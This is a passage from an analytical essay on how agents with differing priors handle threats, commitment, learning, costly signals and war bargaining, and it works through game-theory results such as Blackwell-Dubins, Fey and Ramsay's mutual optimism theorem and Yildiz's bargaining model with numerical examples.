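Rohin Shah, who was summarizing Clifton's post for the *Alignment Newsletter*, doubted in the comments that priors were the right way to describe the problem. He preferred to say that what you should do depends on who your partner is, which you may not know, and that you can do arbitrarily badly if you are wrong about them. Shah thought the problem would disappear if an agent had a well-specified Bayesian belief about its partner, but he argued that the two agents could not both have such beliefs. If A has beliefs about B, and B has beliefs about A, then A must have beliefs about itself, which he first called impossible and later "usually impossible".

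Michael Dennis replied that game theorists have a standard way around this. They give both agents beliefs over the same set of possible worlds, where each world includes every agent's memories and the state of everything else. What A thinks B believes about A then follows from A's beliefs about worlds. The agents have to agree on which worlds are possible, but they can assign different probabilities to them. The same distinction separates Harsanyi's types from his common prior. Dennis added that a common prior collapses much of the hierarchy of beliefs, whereas with different priors all of it may matter.

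Clifton agreed that standard game theory avoids the regress by specifying a common prior, but he pointed out that somebody has to choose that prior, which is the prior selection problem again. He also thought the formal language was useful for correcting people who expect Bayesian reasoning to make the problem go away.

Shah also worried that reasoning about ideal agents would encourage solutions that fail with real ones. He argued that developers who could coordinate completely would deploy one agent instead of two, so the problem arises only when agents do not know everything about each other. That seems right, but "you don't know who your partner is" covers many kinds of ignorance, and Clifton isolates one that developers might be able to address.

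Dennis's answer shows that mutual beliefs can be well defined, but it doesn't show that agents who choose their strategies by Bayesian reasoning will consider each other's actual strategies possible. Suppose two agents play the same game repeatedly, and each thinks the other is following a fixed routine such as "always fight" or "always yield". Each agent's best plan is to watch the other and adapt. But neither has considered that the other might also be adapting, so each gives zero probability to the other's actual strategy. Evidence can't correct this, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero.

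Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993) that players can learn to predict each other's moves without a common prior. Each player's prior only has to give some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others are actually using. Kalai and Lehrer called this small probability a grain of truth. When every player's prior meets this condition, the players eventually predict each other well, and their play comes close to an equilibrium.

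A broad set of strategies that meets this condition is hard to find, because the best response to uncertainty over a set of strategies usually falls outside the set. Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein found one in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). Their set contains every strategy that a computer could follow, along with the best responses to a wide range of priors over the set itself. They built it using a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult it. When any definite answer would contradict itself, the oracle answers at random. In 2025 Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter, Leike and Taylor extended this work and showed that computation can approximate the solution as closely as one likes.

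These results answer Shah's doubt in principle, since two Bayesian agents can reason about each other without either ruling out the truth. But they offer much less protection against a failed threat. The agents in these constructions all consult the same oracle, which is a form of coordination. Convergence also takes time, and the worst threat may come in the first encounter. Even in the long run, Kalai and Lehrer's players learn only to predict the moves that actually occur. A Target that always gives in never sees what would have happened if it had refused, so it may never correct a mistaken belief about that.

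## Why do evidence and talk not remove the difference?

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that, under certain conditions, Bayesians with different priors who observe the same events come to agree about the future. Parmigiani (2012) summarizes the result in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*: all rational and "not too opinionated" agents will agree if they share enough data. If this applied to the Threatener and the Target, they would come to agree after watching enough threats.

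### What the theorem requires

Suppose two agents have priors $P$ and $Q$ over an endless series of observations $x_1, x_2, \dots$. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture on the theorem, measures their disagreement by the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any future event $E$. After $n$ shared observations, this gap is

$$\sup_E \big|\, P(E \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) - Q(E \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) \,\big|.$$

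If both agents see the same data, update by Bayes' rule, and give no zero probability to anything the other thinks might happen, they can be certain from the start that the gap will shrink towards zero as $n$ grows.

This last condition is strict because it also applies to endless series of observations. Suppose the Target is certain that exactly 5% of Threateners can bind themselves, and the Threatener is certain that exactly 30% can. Both think any short run of executions is possible, but each rules out the long-run frequency the other expects. Because both are certain, no record of past threats will change either one's mind. They would meet the condition if they instead spread their probability over every frequency between 0 and 1, however unevenly.

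*Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* argues that a theory of learning needs substantive restrictions on people's beliefs, and that researchers should base these on what they know about human behaviour, ideally from experiments.

### Too few tests

The theorem sets no deadline, and evidence about commitment accumulates slowly, because only a refusal tests a threat.

Suppose both agents can see a public record of refused threats, and that both types of Threatener make threats equally often. Statisticians often describe uncertainty about a proportion with a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. An agent with this prior reasons as if it had already seen $\alpha$ executions and $\beta$ dropped threats. After $k$ executions in $n$ tests, its credence that the next Threatener is a Commitment type is

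$$\frac{\alpha + k}{\alpha + \beta + n}.$$

The Target starts from a Beta(1, 19) prior, which gives a credence of 0.05. The Threatener thinks the Target started from Beta(3, 7), which gives 0.3. The critical risk is 0.1, as before, and the Threatener demands 1.

| Public record | Target's credence | Threatener's estimate of it | What a Commitment type's threat leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 0.05 | 0.30 | Execution |
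| 1 execution in 2 tests | 0.09 | 0.33 | Execution |
| 3 executions in 10 tests | 0.13 | 0.30 | Payment |
| 30 executions in 100 tests | 0.26 | 0.30 | Payment |

After two tests, the agents are almost as far apart as they were at the start. After ten, they still disagree, but both numbers are above the critical risk, so the Target pays. But a Threatener that could choose its demand would ask for almost 3, and the Target would pay only 1.3, so that threat would still be carried out. Even after a hundred tests, the Target would pay no more than 2.6.

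With this prior, the Target will not give in until it has seen at least two threats carried out, and some Target lost 10 each time. If no threats are ever carried out, the Threatener needs to see 21 refusals before its estimate falls below 0.1. When carrying out even one threat would be a catastrophe, the Target's evidence comes too late to help.

The evidence can also stop coming. After three executions in ten tests, Targets start paying, so there are no more tests. If those ten tests were a fluke and only 5% of Threateners can bind themselves, Targets will go on paying when they should refuse. Their credence would fall back below 0.1 only after eleven more refusals without an execution. The Target making the first of these refusals would expect to lose 0.33 more than by paying, and much of the benefit would go to other Targets.

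*Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* notes that people often have little incentive to experiment. Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *Superstition and Rational Learning*, asked which false beliefs would survive among patient, rational people who do experiment. Their main example is the Code of Hammurabi, under which an accused person leapt into a river. If the accused drowned, the accuser got the accused's house. If the accused survived, the accuser was put to death. This system depended on the false belief that the guilty were more likely to drown.

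Fudenberg and Levine argue that a simpler belief, that lightning strikes criminals, would collapse because patient young people would commit a few crimes to see what happened. An accuser, however, can act only after a crime. If crimes are rare, an accuser who lied to test the river would seldom have a chance to use what they learned, so even a patient accuser may never try it.

When threats are rare, a Target is in the same position as the accuser. It can refuse only after someone threatens it, and what it learns may not be useful for years. A patient Target that faces frequent threats has a better reason to test some of them by refusing, if it can survive being wrong.

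### Evidence that fits two explanations

Even a long record may not settle the most important question for the Target, which is whether this Threatener is bound. The Target cannot observe this, and the theorem is only about what the agents will observe next.

In Clifton's numerical version of his example about unfair offers, a Proposer offers a share of a sum worth 1 to a Responder, who has been turning down every offer below 0.2. In one explanation, a dislike of unfairness accounts for 0.15 of this threshold and concern for reputation accounts for 0.05. In the other, these numbers are reversed. Both explanations predict the same refusals, so the Proposer's credences in them never change.

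Now the two play a game that both know will not be repeated, so reputation no longer matters. The Responder will accept anything above 0.15 if the first explanation is right and anything above 0.05 if the second is. Suppose the Proposer is 90% confident in the second explanation. It expects 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 from offering just over 0.05, and 0.85 from offering just over 0.15, so it makes the lower offer. If the first explanation is right, the Responder refuses and both get nothing.

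Agents may also make the evidence ambiguous on purpose by acting in ways that hide their private information, as Clifton points out. A Threatener without a commitment device can carry out its early threats at a loss, like the weak monopolist in Kreps and Wilson's model, so that its record looks like a Commitment type's.

In these cases, the evidence cannot distinguish between the explanations. But Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) found in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that slightly different views of what the evidence means can be enough to keep agents disagreeing, even when each is almost sure the evidence will reveal the truth.

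Their model can be adapted to threats. Suppose the Threatener and the Target both study a long public record of minor disputes to find out whether a certain kind of agent can bind itself. The Threatener thinks such agents stand firm in 70% of these disputes if they can bind themselves and in 30% if they cannot. The Target thinks the figures are 60% and 40%. Each is about 99% confident that its figures are right to within half a percentage point. Each assigns the remaining 1% to the possibility that the record is uninformative, in which case any frequency is equally likely.

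The frequency in the record settles at 70%. Anyone who shares the Threatener's view of the evidence concludes that these agents can bind themselves, and reaches a credence of 0.998 even from a prior of 0.05. The Target expected 60% or 40%, so it decides that the record is uninformative and keeps its prior of 0.05. More data make the Target more confident that the frequency is 70%, and therefore more confident that the record is uninformative.

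The Threatener and the Target now both expect these agents to stand firm in 70% of future disputes, so their predictions have merged, as Blackwell and Dubins proved they would. But they still disagree about what the 70% means. If the Threatener assumes the Target shares its interpretation of the record, it will commit to a threat that the Target will refuse.

In Acemoglu and colleagues' example, the agents have priors of 1/3 and 2/3, and their credences stay at least 1/3 apart whatever evidence they see. Each knows how the other interprets the evidence, so each is nearly certain that it will learn the truth and that the other will not.

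The Target can reasonably doubt evidence that is too surprising, even if its reaction may look stubborn. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors who find nuclear residue at three sites in a country and take it as strong evidence of a secret weapons programme. If they found residue everywhere, they would start to wonder whether their measurements were wrong.

Acemoglu and colleagues proved that in any standard model of learning, some arbitrarily small doubt about the evidence can cause lasting disagreement, but not that every small doubt does. In one common type of model, disagreement can persist if the agents think large surprises are only moderately unlikely, but it disappears if they think the probability of a surprise falls with its size as quickly as it does under a bell curve. When the doubt is small enough, the agents' credences are also close for a long middle period,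 before the finer details of the data make them diverge again. If the agents met during this period, the threat might not be carried out.

### Can agents with different priors learn to predict each other?

The Threatener does not need to share the Target's prior if it can learn what the Target will do. Economists sometimes assume that players have learned this, and study equilibria in which players know each other's strategies but disagree about the probabilities of chance events. *Learning to Play Bayesian Games* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 2002) argues that learning rarely leads to such an equilibrium, because players who see enough to learn each other's strategies usually also see enough to correct their beliefs about chance events.

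In one of their examples, chance picks left or right with equal probability. One player sees the result and always makes the matching move. Two others, who do not see it, each choose between a sure 3/4 and a bet on that player's move. One bettor gets 1 if the move is left and believes that chance picks left 90% of the time, while the other gets 1 if the move is right and believes the same about right. Both know that the first player's move matches the result, so each expects to get 0.9 from the bet and takes it.

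This is an equilibrium given their priors, but it cannot last once the bettors have watched enough moves. They will see that each move occurs half the time and that their bets are worth only 0.5, so they will take the sure 3/4. If they never saw the moves, they could keep their priors, but they also could not learn the other player's strategy.

The same problem affects the earlier example in which the Threatener thinks one Target in five is prepared, the Target's developer thinks half are, and each knows what the other will do. If the developer is right, a Threatener that learned from experience would stop making threats once it saw half of its Targets refuse, because it needs at least two in three to give in. The agents might start in this equilibrium, but they would leave it if they kept meeting and could see the results.

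Dekel and colleagues found exceptions, and they agree that some situations are better modelled without a common prior. They object only to assuming that players with different priors will still be in equilibrium. Their argument is reassuring for agents that meet often and can see what happens. But it suggests that agents with different priors will usually also be wrong about each other's strategies if they meet only once or their encounters stay secret.

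### Why words alone carry little

Talking is quicker than learning from experience. The Threatener could say that it has bound itself, or the Target could say beforehand that it would not believe a threat.

The Threatener wants to seem committed whether or not it is. A Non-Commitment type will therefore claim to be bound as readily as a Commitment type, so the Target learns nothing from the claim. Economists call such statements cheap talk, because the speaker gives up nothing by making them and nobody can check them.

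The Target has a similar problem. If its credence is 0.05, it wants the Threatener to know this, because the Threatener would then leave it alone. A Target with a credence of 0.3 would give in to a threat, so it also wants the Threatener to think its credence is 0.05. Both kinds of Target will claim the lower credence, so the Threatener can't tell them apart by what they say. Ann and Bob could reach agreement by announcing their credences only because neither had a reason to lie. Agents would again have a reason to lie if an agreed procedure required them to report their credences.

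### Costly signals

A costly signal works if a bluffer would hesitate to send it. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two kinds. A state's leaders can tie their hands by publicly promising not to back down, or they can sink costs by spending money they will not get back whatever happens, for example on mobilizing troops.

In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff, whether they signal by tying their hands or by spending money beforehand. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Tying their hands makes backing down worse for them if they are challenged, whereas money they have already spent does not affect whether fighting is better than backing down.

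*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) added two more kinds of cost. Installment costs are fixed costs the sender must pay later, such as the upkeep of a nuclear base in an ally's territory. The sender pays reducible costs at the start but can recover them by carrying out the threat, much like the Threatener's deposit with a lawyer. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds made a signal more credible when costs were high. When costs were low, only reducible costs made a signal more credible than one that cost nothing.

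Sinking costs, or giving up some payoff in advance to be believed, would not help the Threatener in Clifton's model. Both types gain 1 if the Target gives in, so a Non-Commitment type would give up just as much. The signal has to take less from an agent that can bind itself than from one that is bluffing. Suppose demonstrating a working commitment device lowers the Threatener's payoff by 0.5, and faking the demonstration lowers it by 2. A bluffer would lose 1 overall even if the Target gave in, so a Target that knows these figures can trust the demonstration.

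If the Target has a different idea of what faking costs, the signal can do harm. Suppose both agents know that they share a prior of 0.05 that the Threatener is a Commitment type, and that every Commitment type would give the demonstration. The Threatener thinks that faking is expensive and that only 5% of Non-Commitment types would do it. It assumes the Target thinks so too, and expects the demonstration to raise the Target's credence to

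$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.05} \approx 0.51.$$

But the Target thinks that faking is cheap and that 75% of Non-Commitment types would do it. Its credence rises only to

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.75} \approx 0.07.$$

The Threatener commits, the Target refuses, and the Threatener carries out the threat. The Threatener had spent resources on a demonstration that gave it false confidence. Without the demonstration, it would have known that the Target's credence was 0.05, below the critical risk, and would have made no threat.

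Disagreements of this kind might help explain a puzzle that Fearon left open. The reasoning that rules out bluffing in his model seems plausible, but it does not hold in every real case. A leader might bluff if they thought their opponent had overestimated the cost of bluffing. Quek's results also suggest how an honest signal could fail, since the sender may think a modest sacrifice is convincing while the audience gives that sacrifice no more weight than words.

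A signal that made the sender give up more would leave less room for disagreement about who would fake it, but a Commitment type will not give up more than 1 to gain 1. The signal therefore has to be worth sending for a Threatener that can bind itself and not worth sending for one that cannot, and both sides have to know this. An outside expert might be able to check how hard it is to fake a particular device or, for a computer program, a machine-checked proof of commitment. That is probably easier than finding out how many strangers can bind themselves.

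## Can open disagreement about who would win cause a war?

In Clifton's model, a Threatener that knew the Target's credence would never commit to a threat that the Target was going to refuse. But a disagreement about who would win a war can lead to fighting even when each country knows exactly what the other expects. Each may think the other's expectation is foolish and prefer fighting to any settlement the other would accept.

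### When no division satisfies both sides

Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 1 to each of them, which they can divide however they like. If they fight, the winner takes all of it. Country 1 thinks it would win with probability $p_1$, and fighting would cost it $c_1$. It therefore expects $p_1 - c_1$ from a war and will not accept a smaller share in peace. Country 2 likewise wants at least $p_2 - c_2$. No division satisfies both countries if these minimum shares add up to more than the whole territory:

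$$(p_1 - c_1) + (p_2 - c_2) > 1, \quad \text{or} \quad p_1 + p_2 - 1 > c_1 + c_2.$$

Only one country can win, so the two countries' estimates of their own chances of winning should add up to 1. If they add up to more, they cannot both be right. Political scientists call this mutual optimism. The second form of the condition compares the excess over 1 with the combined cost of fighting.

If the countries agree about the odds, there is no excess, and the range of divisions both would accept is as wide as the combined cost of war. This is true whether they are evenly matched or one of them is almost certain to win. The University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation likewise argues that power affects who gains more from a settlement but not how likely war is (IGCC, 2025).

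Now suppose country 1 expects to win with probability 0.7 and country 2 with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost each of them 0.1. Country 1 wants at least 0.6 of the territory and country 2 wants at least 0.5, which adds up to 1.1. No division satisfies both, because the two probabilities add up to 1.3, and the excess of 0.3 over 1 is greater than the combined cost of 0.2. If fighting cost each country 0.2 instead, they would want at least 0.5 and 0.4, and they could settle despite the same disagreement. A settlement can also be impossible when only one country thinks it is more likely to win. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.45 and costs of 0.1 each, the minimum shares are 0.7 and 0.35, which add up to 1.05.

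Telling the countries about each other's expectations does not necessarily help. If they have the same information and differ only in their priors, country 1 learns nothing about country 2's weapons from hearing that country 2 expects to win. It just thinks country 2 overrates its army, and it still wants 0.6. If country 2 could have private information, however, country 1 might suspect a secret weapon and lower its own estimate.

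War here is like a bet that two agents with different priors would both accept even though a bookmaker takes a cut. If the countries divided the territory 0.55 to 0.45, each would expect to gain 0.05 by fighting instead, even though the war would destroy a total of 0.2. An ordinary bet on who would win would destroy less, but they could not settle it without fighting the war.

### Learning by fighting

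The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* that wars usually break out because two sides in a crisis have conflicting estimates of their bargaining power. *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (Slantchev and Tarar, 2011) describes this as one of the most widely accepted explanations of war. It adds that most of the informal literature since Blainey explains why optimistic countries would not offer each other acceptable terms, but includes little about how this leads to fighting.

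Smith and Stam's *Bargaining and the Nature of War* (2004) models countries that bargain while they fight. The war follows a random walk, in which the advantage moves back and forth by chance, one step at a time. The countries have different priors about who would win a fight to the finish, and this disagreement is one of the basic possible causes of war in the model.

Fighting can end such a disagreement because both countries see the results. In a simpler case than Smith and Stam's, suppose a country's credence that it would win the war always equals its credence that it would win the next battle. Country 1 starts as if it had seen itself win 7 battles out of 10, and country 2 starts as if it had seen country 1 win only 4 out of 10, so their expectations of winning are the original 0.7 and 0.6. They update on each new battle by Bayes' rule. Fighting to the end would still cost each of them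 0.1.

| Battles fought | Excess of the two expectations over 1 | Can they settle? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | No |
| 2 | 0.25 | No |
| 5 | 0.20 | Yes, on exactly one division |
| 10 | 0.15 | Yes, on a range of divisions |

After $n$ battles, the excess is $3/(10+n)$, whichever side won them. The countries can therefore settle while they still disagree about the odds, once the disagreement is small enough compared with the cost of fighting on. If they interpreted the battles differently, for instance because each blamed its defeats on the weather, settling could take much longer.

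A longer war also leaves less disagreement for the next crisis, which fits two results in Smith and Stam's model. Disputes are less likely to lead to armed conflict after a long war than after a short one. If another war does break out, the longer and more costly the previous war was, the shorter the new one is likely to be.

Prewar optimism may matter less than this suggests. In Slantchev's model in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, states learn from battles and from the offers they make and reject, and they learn more from the offers. They settle before either side has won. Slantchev concluded that fighting stops being useful when it no longer provides information, and that a state can start a war without believing it will win.

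### Could a common prior produce the same disagreement?

Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, objected that Smith and Stam did not need to assume differing priors, because countries with a common prior can draw different conclusions from the same event. In their example, countries A and B have watched a distant war in which somebody used a new weapon. There are six equally likely states of the world, and A would beat B in states 1 and 2. The distant war has ruled out states 3 and 4. The true state is 2, but A's private information leaves states 2 and 6 possible, while B's leaves 2, 5 and 6. A therefore thinks it has a 1/2 chance of winning, while B thinks A's chance is only 1/3.

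Both countries then learn that the state is not 6. A becomes certain that it would win, while B's credence that A would win rises only to 1/2, so their disagreement grows from 1/6 to 1/2. In another of Fey and Ramsay's examples, two countries start with the same credence and disagree only after they learn the same fact.

In these examples, countries with a common prior disagree, but only because they don't know each other's credences. Suppose A had honestly announced its credence of 1/2 at the start. Each country knows what the other could have learned, so B could have ruled out state 5, in which A would have known that it would lose. B's credence would then have risen to 1/2, the same as A's. By Aumann's theorem, countries with a common prior must agree once their credences are common knowledge, and Fey and Ramsay accept this limit. Their objection therefore works only when the disagreement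 is hidden.

Fey and Ramsay also argued that differing priors explain very little. Differences in priors that come from education, culture or experience should count as differences in information, and it is unclear what any other differences in priors would represent. They compared saying that nations fight because their priors differ to saying that nations fight because they like to.

This complaint is fair against a theory that stops there, but Smith and Stam's model also has implications for how one war affects the next, which researchers could check against the historical record. In their reply, *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"* (2006), Smith and Stam defended noncommon priors as a useful way to study how rational actors might settle a disagreement during a war.

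### A theorem against mutual optimism

Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, went further and argued that mutual optimism cannot cause war between rational countries. They introduce the idea with a game in which two players each roll a die and see only their own number. Each then says whether they want to play. If both do, the player with the higher number gets 1 and the other gets −1, or both get 0 if they tie. Each player also loses an amount less than 1/6 whenever they both play. If either declines, both get 0.

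A player who did not think about the other's reasoning would play with a 4, since it beats three of the six numbers and loses to only two. But an opponent with a 3 or less would decline, so one who wants to play must have at least a 4. A player with a 4 can therefore at best tie, and should decline. Both players can work this out, so anyone who still wants to play must have a 5 or a 6, which means a player with a 5 should decline too. Two players with sixes would tie and pay the cost for nothing, so nobody ever plays.

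Fey and Ramsay argue that an enemy's willingness to fight is bad news, just as the other player's willingness to play is. A country with an encouraging secret report on its own troops should realize that an enemy who is ready to fight has probably received one too.

If the players have different priors, this reasoning doesn't necessarily rule out every game. Suppose a referee picks the winner of a tie, and each player is sure the referee prefers them. Two players with sixes would both want to play, even if they knew each other's opinion of the referee.

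According to the theorem, war does not occur in any Bayesian Nash equilibrium if certain conditions hold. War must break out only if both countries stand firm, and either must be able to choose a negotiated settlement instead. The terms of the settlement can depend on the facts but not on which country asked to negotiate. War must cost more than negotiating, and both countries must know when a war is about to happen. They must also have a common prior and draw every conclusion that their information allows.

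The proof adds up what the two countries expect. Let $W$ be the set of circumstances in which they fight, and let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the shares they would get by negotiating. Each country stands firm throughout $W$, so on average it must expect at least as much from war as from negotiating. Adding the two countries' averages gives

$$E[p_1 + p_2 \mid W] \;\ge\; E[r_1 + r_2 \mid W] + E[c_1 + c_2 \mid W].$$

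One of them wins the war, so the left side equals 1. The negotiated shares also add up to 1, so both countries could have been right to stand firm only if fighting had no costs. War does have costs, so at least one of them was wrong to stand firm.

This step works only if both countries average with the same probabilities. If each used its own prior, the left side could be 1.3, as it was when they expected to win with probabilities 0.7 and 0.6. Suppose negotiations would give country 1 a share of 0.55 and country 2 the remaining 0.45. Country 1 expects 0.6 from fighting and country 2 expects 0.5, so both stand firm, even though either could stop the war. Fey and Ramsay acknowledge that some pairs of differing priors lead to war in their setting. The theorem therefore rules out mutual optimism as a cause of war only for countries that share a prior.

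### Reasoning errors that act like different priors

Leaders do not always reason as well as the theorem requires. Fey and Ramsay considered a leader whose advisers report when something is true and say nothing when it is false. An ideal reasoner would infer from their silence that it is false, but a busy leader may not notice the silence. They proved that war still does not occur if leaders overlook or ignore information in this way, provided the leaders never rule out the truth and their errors satisfy a condition called nestedness. This condition requires that whenever two of the sets of states of the world that a leader might consider possible overlap, one contains the other.

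Their example without nestedness has four states. Country 1 would win in states 2 and 4, and country 2 would win in states 1 and 3. The common prior gives states 1 to 4 probabilities of 1/4, 3/8, 1/4 and 1/8. In state 4, both countries know the state and do not fight. Otherwise, country 2 knows only that the state is 1, 2 or 3, so it gives itself a 4/7 chance of winning.

Country 1 recognizes state 2 when it occurs, so it should be able to rule out state 2 whenever it does not recognize it, but it fails to do so. In state 1 it thinks the state is 1 or 2, and in state 3 it thinks the state is 2 or 3. Because it counts the favourable state 2 as possible in both cases, it expects to win with probability 3/5 when it is certain to lose. The two countries' estimates of their own chances of winning then add up to about 1.17. If the combined cost of war is below 0.17, some settlements would leave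 both countries preferring to fight.

Fey and Ramsay also proved that for any finite game with a common prior and reasoning errors of this general kind, there is a matching game in which the countries reason perfectly but have different priors, and vice versa. Each choice has the same expected payoff for a country in both games, so the country has the same reasons to fight or settle. They call the choice between the two descriptions largely a matter of taste, but prefer the one with errors because it explains where the disagreement comes from.

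Because of this equivalence, an observer who sees two confident countries reject every compromise cannot tell whether they started with different priors or misread the same evidence. Better intelligence analysis would help only if they misread the evidence. The equivalence also weakens Fey and Ramsay's earlier complaint that differing priors explain nothing, since a researcher can use a model with differing priors to represent ordinary mistakes without knowing their details.

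### Can one country impose peace?

Slantchev and Tarar replied that mutual optimism can cause war even between rational countries, because optimistic countries take risks in bargaining. In their model, a country satisfied with the current division makes a single offer to a dissatisfied rival, which accepts it or goes to war. Only the rival knows whether it is strong or weak.

Suppose a strong rival would win with probability 0.7 and a weak one with probability 0.3, and war would cost each side 0.1. A strong rival will accept 0.6 or more of the territory and a weak one 0.2 or more. The satisfied country can be sure of peace by offering 0.6, which leaves it with 0.4. If it offers 0.2, it keeps 0.8 if the rival is weak, but it fights and expects only 0.2 if the rival is strong. Let $q$ be its credence that the rival is strong. The low offer is worth

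$$0.8(1-q) + 0.2q = 0.8 - 0.6q,$$

which is more than 0.4 if $q$ is below 2/3. War then breaks out if the rival is in fact strong. Slantchev and Tarar call the satisfied country optimistic when $q$ is below this threshold and the rival optimistic when it is strong. In this model, war occurs exactly when both are optimistic.

This is the gamble in Fearon's explanation of war, except that the satisfied country does not know its rival's strength, rather than its rival's costs. The gamble can lead to war even when some division would satisfy both sides. If $q$ is 0.6, the satisfied country expects to win with probability 0.46 and a strong rival expects to win with probability 0.7. These add up to 0.16 more than 1, which is less than the combined cost of war, 0.2, so both would rather give the rival, say, 0.62 of the territory than fight. But the satisfied country expects 0.44 from the low offer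 and at most 0.4 from any offer a strong rival would accept, so it makes the low offer and risks war.

Fey and Ramsay had already argued that such wars do not really come from mutual optimism. When the rival refuses, the satisfied country learns that the rival is strong. It would then rather give up 0.6 than fight, but the rules of the game do not allow another offer. If the two countries had a hotline, one would call and propose a deal that the other would accept.

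Slantchev and Tarar pointed out that one refusal may not end the satisfied country's optimism. Suppose the rival's chance of winning is 1/4 if it is weak, 1/2 if moderate and 3/4 if strong. Its refusal of the lowest offer then shows only that it is not weak. If the satisfied country starts with credences of 1/3 that the rival is moderate and 0.3 that it is strong, the refusal raises its credence that the rival is strong to about 0.47. If war costs each side 0.1, the satisfied country would still rather make a middling offer, which a strong rival would refuse, than one that guarantees peace.

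They also found that if the satisfied country could always use a hotline to stop a war, it would never have to concede anything. It could propose more talks whenever its rival decided to fight, and the current division would last forever. The rival would be worse off than if it had fought, however strong it was and whatever either side believed.

The same thing can happen in Fey and Ramsay's game. Suppose both countries know that each has an even chance of winning and that war costs each of them 1/4, so war is worth 1/4 to each. Suppose negotiations would give 4/5 of the territory to one country and 1/5 to the other. The second country would rather fight, but the first can prevent the war by choosing to negotiate. Neither country is uncertain about anything, so the peace has nothing to do with their beliefs. Slantchev and Tarar argue that a reasonable model of bargaining should give each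 country at least as much as it expects to get from fighting.

Fey and Ramsay chose their assumptions to exclude other causes of war. Suppose a country that stood firm while the other negotiated would get the whole territory. If both had an even chance of winning and war cost each of them less than half the territory's value, they would both stand firm and fight, even with no uncertainty. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, which Fey and Ramsay did not want to count as mutual optimism.

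Their theorem is convincing for wars that either side could call off, but few wars are like that, since a country under attack usually cannot stop the war just by proposing talks. Slantchev and Tarar also observe that being willing to fight in a crisis reveals less than being willing to play the dice game. A player with a low number has nothing to gain by agreeing to play, but a weak country may stand firm in the hope of better terms, so its opponent cannot simply infer that it is strong.

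The dispute about the rules matters less when disagreement is open and comes from differing priors. If country 1 puts its chance of winning at 0.7, country 2 puts its own at 0.6, and each has war costs of 0.1, both stand firm in Fey and Ramsay's game when the available settlement gives country 1 between 0.5 and 0.6. In a game with a single offer, country 1 would have to offer 0.5 to satisfy country 2. It would rather fight than keep the remaining 0.5, because it expects 0.6 from war.

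### When both sides know the balance of power

Countries can also fight when they agree about who would win, if one of them is wrong about what the other knows. *What the Enemy Knows* (Chadefaux, 2018) examines the role of common knowledge in the rationality of war. To see why this matters, suppose country 1 has secretly become weaker and now has a 0.3 chance of winning. Country 2's spies have found out, but country 1 thinks country 2 probably still believes the old figure of 0.7. War would again reduce each country's payoff by 0.1.

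Country 1 makes a demand, and a refusal means war. If country 2 still believed the old figure, it would expect only 0.2 from fighting and would let country 1 have 0.8 of the territory. Since it knows the truth, it expects 0.6 and will concede at most 0.4. If country 1 demands 0.8, it will get either 0.8 or a war worth 0.2 to it. This is better than safely demanding 0.4 if country 1 assigns a probability above 1/3 to country 2 still believing the old figure. In that case, country 1 demands 0.8, country 2 refuses, and they go to war.

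The two countries' expectations of winning add up to 1, so there is no mutual optimism. Country 1 has made the same kind of mistake as Clifton's Threatener and would have asked for less if it had known what country 2 believed. Country 2 could try to tell country 1, but it would want to claim to have seen through the bluff whether or not it had.

### Evidence from history and wargames

Historians often describe the First World War as a war that both sides expected to win. Fey and Ramsay question whether this optimism explains why Germany fought. They cite the German general Moltke, who wrote that, with the prospect of a conflict with Russia within a year or two, Germany had no alternative to a preventive war while it could still come out of it fairly well. A leader can reason this way without being optimistic if a rising rival cannot commit to peace.

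Moltke's remark supports that explanation, but it does not rule out disagreement about the odds, since Germany's leaders could have feared the future and still overestimated their current chances. Fey and Ramsay suggest that when several explanations have historical support, scholars should prefer those consistent with rational behaviour. But their theorem makes mutual optimism inconsistent with rationality only if the leaders shared a prior, which is hard to establish from the historical record.

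Experiments can record what people expect before they decide whether to fight. *Overconfidence in wargames* (Johnson et al., 2006) found that players in experimental wargames overestimated how well they would do, and that the more overconfident players were more likely to attack. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more often.

These results support a link between optimism and aggression, and they fit the view that people enter conflicts with inflated expectations even without favorable private information. They do not show that open disagreement causes war, because an overconfident player may attack on the assumption that its opponent is weak and knows it. Such a player might back down on learning that the opponent was just as confident. To test whether open disagreement causes war, an experiment would have to show each player the other's forecast and let them negotiate before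 either could attack.

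## When does disagreement make bargaining fail?

Optimism often does less harm in negotiations than one might expect, because bargainers usually need the other side to agree to whatever they hope to get. A union that expects to be stronger next month still needs the firm to sign next month's contract, and the firm may be just as confident. By contrast, a country that expects to win a war can start one without its rival's consent.

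### Optimism about who will make the next offer

In the standard model of bargaining, developed by Ståhl and Rubinstein, two sides divide a sum that shrinks with every round of delay. In each round, one side makes an offer, and the other accepts it or waits for the next round. If both know from the start who will make every offer, they agree in the first round. The side making an offer has an advantage, because it only has to offer the other side what that side would get by waiting. Bargaining power therefore depends on who will make offers and when.

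Yildiz (2003), in *Bargaining Without a Common Prior*, changed one assumption. Chance picks who makes each offer, and the two sides can assign different probabilities to its picks. Each knows what the other believes. If side 1 gives itself a probability $p_1$ of making a certain offer and side 2 gives itself $p_2$, their optimism about that offer is

$$y = p_1 + p_2 - 1.$$

It is 0 if they agree about the odds and 1 if each is certain to be picked.

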